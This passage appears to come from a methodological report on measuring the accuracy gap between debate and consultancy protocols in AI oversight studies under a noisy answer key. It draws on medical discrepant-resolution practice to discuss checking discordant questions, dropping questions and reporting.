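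Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied a similar trade-off in training language models, assuming that a label from a small model cost a tenth as much as a high-quality one. With a budget worth 64 high-quality labels or fewer, buying only cheap labels gave the most accurate model. With a budget worth 1,024 or more, buying only high-quality labels did, and in between a mixture was best. These thresholds don't apply to comparing protocols, because they depend on what a model learns from its labels. But a comparison can also mix cheap and careful labels, using the judges' verdicts to identify which questions are worth a careful one.

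### Checking only the questions where verdicts differ

Key errors cancel on questions where the verdicts agree, so researchers measuring the gap need a correct key only for the discordant questions. If 25% of 300 shared questions are discordant, they need 75 checks. Dorner and Hardt's theorem doesn't cover this strategy, because in their set-up the team builds its key without knowing how the two classifiers answered.

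When validators label only discordant questions, the average number of labels per question falls from m to ψm, and the quantity to minimise becomes (S + ψmL)/(2M − 1)². If validators are 90% accurate and ψ = 25%, using three per discordant question is cheaper than using one when the sessions for a question cost more than about one label. At S = 10, a study with three validators on each discordant question would cost about 2,290 label units, compared with 2,769 for three on every question. At S = 2, it would cost about 590, compared with 897 for the cheapest design in the table above.

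Carefully correcting the key on every discordant question restores the true gap between protocols, even when the errors are not random. A majority vote over the whole key only reduces the distortion.

Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, made 108 comparisons of classifiers on nine data sets. Labels on the disagreements were enough to settle every choice by accuracy. They were not enough to settle any choice by a measure that also counts the classifiers' confidence, because two classifiers can give the same answer with different confidence. A score based on judges' probabilities, such as the logarithmic one in New York, has the same limitation. Suppose a judge gives the marked answer a probability of 95% after a debate and 60% after a consultancy. The verdicts agree, but debate scores 0.66 higher if the marked answer is true and 3.0 lower if it is false. Teams that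 compare such scores also have to check the questions on which the verdicts agree.

This approach requires testing both protocols on the same questions. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) recommends that design for model comparisons anyway, because differences in difficulty between question sets would otherwise be confused with differences between the models.

The checkers must not know which protocol gave which verdict, or their opinion of debate may influence their answers. It is also safer to hide the marked answer from them. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy of a clinically deployed AI algorithm* compared radiologists' reports with an AI system that detects blood clots in the lungs, and two readers reviewed the scans on which the report and the system disagreed. Both readers could see the report and the system's output,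 so their trust in either could have affected the decision.

A checker should also not resemble one of the things it is checking. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* covers four studies that re-tested samples on which a DNA-based panel and older laboratory methods disagreed. The re-tests were also DNA-based, so the authors expected them to favour the panel. The re-tests generally agreed with the panel when only the panel had found a pathogen, but more often agreed with the older methods when only those had found one. The expected bias is therefore less clear in practice. In an oversight study, a checker model from the same family as the judge may repeat the judge's mistakes.

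Researchers must check both the disagreements in which only debate matches the key and those in which only consultancy does. Researchers who hope to show a benefit from debate can easily neglect the first kind, because the key already supports debate there.

Discordant questions are also likely to be harder than the rest, so a checker who is 95% accurate on the whole set may do worse on them. Any remaining errors shrink the measured gap to 2M − 1 times its true size, where M is the checkers' accuracy on the discordant questions.

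### The gap is repaired, the accuracies are not

Suppose the true accuracies are 84% and 74%, the verdicts differ on 25% of questions, and a random 10% of the key is wrong. After perfect checks of the questions where the verdicts differ, the measured accuracies are 78.2% and 68.2%. The gap is exactly 10 points, but both accuracies are 5.8 points too low, because the key is still wrong on a tenth of the questions where the verdicts agree. If the researchers counted every shared verdict as right, as the lung study did, the accuracies would be 92.5% and 82.5%, and the gap would again be 10 points.

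Medical statisticians have long criticised a similar practice called discrepant resolution. Investigators compare a new test with an imperfect reference, re-test only the patients on whom the two disagree, and revise the results accordingly. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that researchers typically advise against the method because its estimates are biased. The FDA, the US regulator of medical tests, adds that even a perfect re-test shows only whether the new test or the reference is right more often, not by how much.

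That last limit doesn't apply to the accuracy gap between protocols. The FDA's warning concerns sensitivity and specificity, the shares of sick and of healthy people whom a test classifies correctly. Investigators don't know how many of the patients with agreeing results are sick, so they don't know the total numbers of sick and healthy patients to divide by. The accuracy gap is divided by the total number of questions, which researchers know.

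Unlike a difference, a ratio of accuracies depends on how many of the shared verdicts are right. The reverse is true in cervical cancer screening. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* describes a study with reliable diagnoses only for women who had at least one positive result. The researchers knew how many cases each test found but not the total number of cases, so they analysed ratios.

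To estimate the accuracies themselves, a team can check a random sample of the agreeing questions, as the FDA recommends for patients with agreeing results. In the example, checking 50 of the 225 agreeing questions would give each accuracy estimate a standard error of about 3 points from sampling the checks, and would not affect the gap.

### Dropping disputed questions

Many teams delete faulty or disputed questions instead of correcting them. If they do this before running any sessions, the comparison is fair but covers a different set of questions. Careful readers agree on the answers to the questions that remain, and debate may help more or less on those than on the deleted ones. Suppose debate leads by 8 points on the 80% of questions that validators find clear and by 18 points on the rest. Its lead over all questions is 10 points, but a team that drops the unclear ones will measure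 8. The FDA warns that leaving out difficult cases makes a medical test look better than it will be in use.

Dropping questions after seeing the verdicts can bias the gap even on the questions that remain. The next table continues the example with 300 shared questions, a true gap of 10 points and a random 10% of the key wrong. Its results are averages, assuming the checkers always find the true answer.

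| What the researchers do | Questions checked | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 8.0 points |
| Correct the key on all discordant questions | 75 | 10.0 |
| Drop the discordant questions with a wrong key | 75 | 9.2 |
| Check where debate's verdict contradicts the key, and correct | 68 | 11.5 |
| Check where debate's verdict contradicts the key, and drop | 68 | 10.6 |
| Check where consultancy's verdict contradicts the key, and correct | 92 | 6.5 |
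| Check where consultancy's verdict contradicts the key, and drop | 92 | 7.8 |
| Check the whole key, and correct or drop | 300 | 10.0 |

With the same key and checkers who make no mistakes, the measured gap ranges from 6.5 to 11.5 points, depending on which protocol's failures prompted the checks. In this example, dropping questions distorts the gap less than one-sided correction does, because a dropped question stops counting against one protocol without starting to count in its favor.

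Some questions have no settled answer, so their keys can't be corrected. The team can keep such a question in the total and give each verdict half a point, so that it adds nothing to the gap. It can also calculate the gap twice, crediting every unsettled discordant question first to debate and then to consultancy. If 7 of the 300 questions are unsettled and discordant, the two results lie 2.3 points above and below the half-point result. The FDA describes a similar option for ambiguous test results, counting them all as positive and then all as negative.

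### What a study should report

When both protocols answer the same questions, the most useful figures are four counts: how often both match the key, only debate does, only consultancy does, and neither does. If the researchers checked the questions that only one protocol matched, they should give the counts before and after the check. Suppose the counts are 182, 50, 25 and 43, and the checkers find a wrong key on 2 of the 50 debate-only questions and 5 of the 25 consultancy-only questions. Debate's lead then rises from 25 questions to 31, or from 8.3 points to 10.3. Dividing 25 by 31 gives λ ≈ 0.81 for this key and pair of protocols.

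Those counts also suggest that the errors did not favour either protocol. After correction, only debate was right on 53 questions, 5 of which had a wrong key, and only consultancy was right on 22, 2 of which had a wrong key. Both rates are about 9%, as random errors would produce. The raw rates, 4% and 20%, differ because they group the questions by the uncorrected key.

Estimating λ for other protocols on the same questions requires an audit of a random sample of the whole key, done by auditors who haven't seen the verdicts. Researchers should report how many questions were checked and how many had a swapped key, no true option or no settled answer. Swapped keys need a separate count because λ = 1 − 2s − u subtracts their share twice and the share of the other two kinds once. Researchers should also report how many options the judges had and how the false ones were chosen.

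Checking only wrong verdicts for faults cannot replace such an audit, because it misses faults that gave a misled judge credit. The New York team tagged bad questions only among the judges' errors, and found about 3 in debates and 1 in consultancies. The debaters' ratings covered right verdicts too, but the debaters had just argued for one of the answers and had seen which one the key marked correct.

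The FDA also asks investigators to state how many subjects they planned to test, and how many they tested, analysed and left out. Medical researchers often omit such details. *Reporting of test comparisons in diagnostic accuracy studies* reviewed 100 studies that compared diagnostic tests and found that only 16 included a diagram of how participants moved through the study. Eighteen used more than one reference standard, and 12 of those did not explain how they chose which one to apply to each participant. An oversight study can do the equivalent by listing every dropped question with the reason and saying whether the decision to drop it came before or after the verdicts.

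Dorner and Hardt suggest publishing each annotator's labels, where privacy allows, as well as the majority vote. These labels help readers judge whether the validators erred independently. Two independent validators who are each wrong on 10% of two-option questions would disagree with each other on 18% of them. If they disagree on only 8%, they make the same mistake on about 6% of the questions, and a majority vote will improve the key less than the formula for M predicts.
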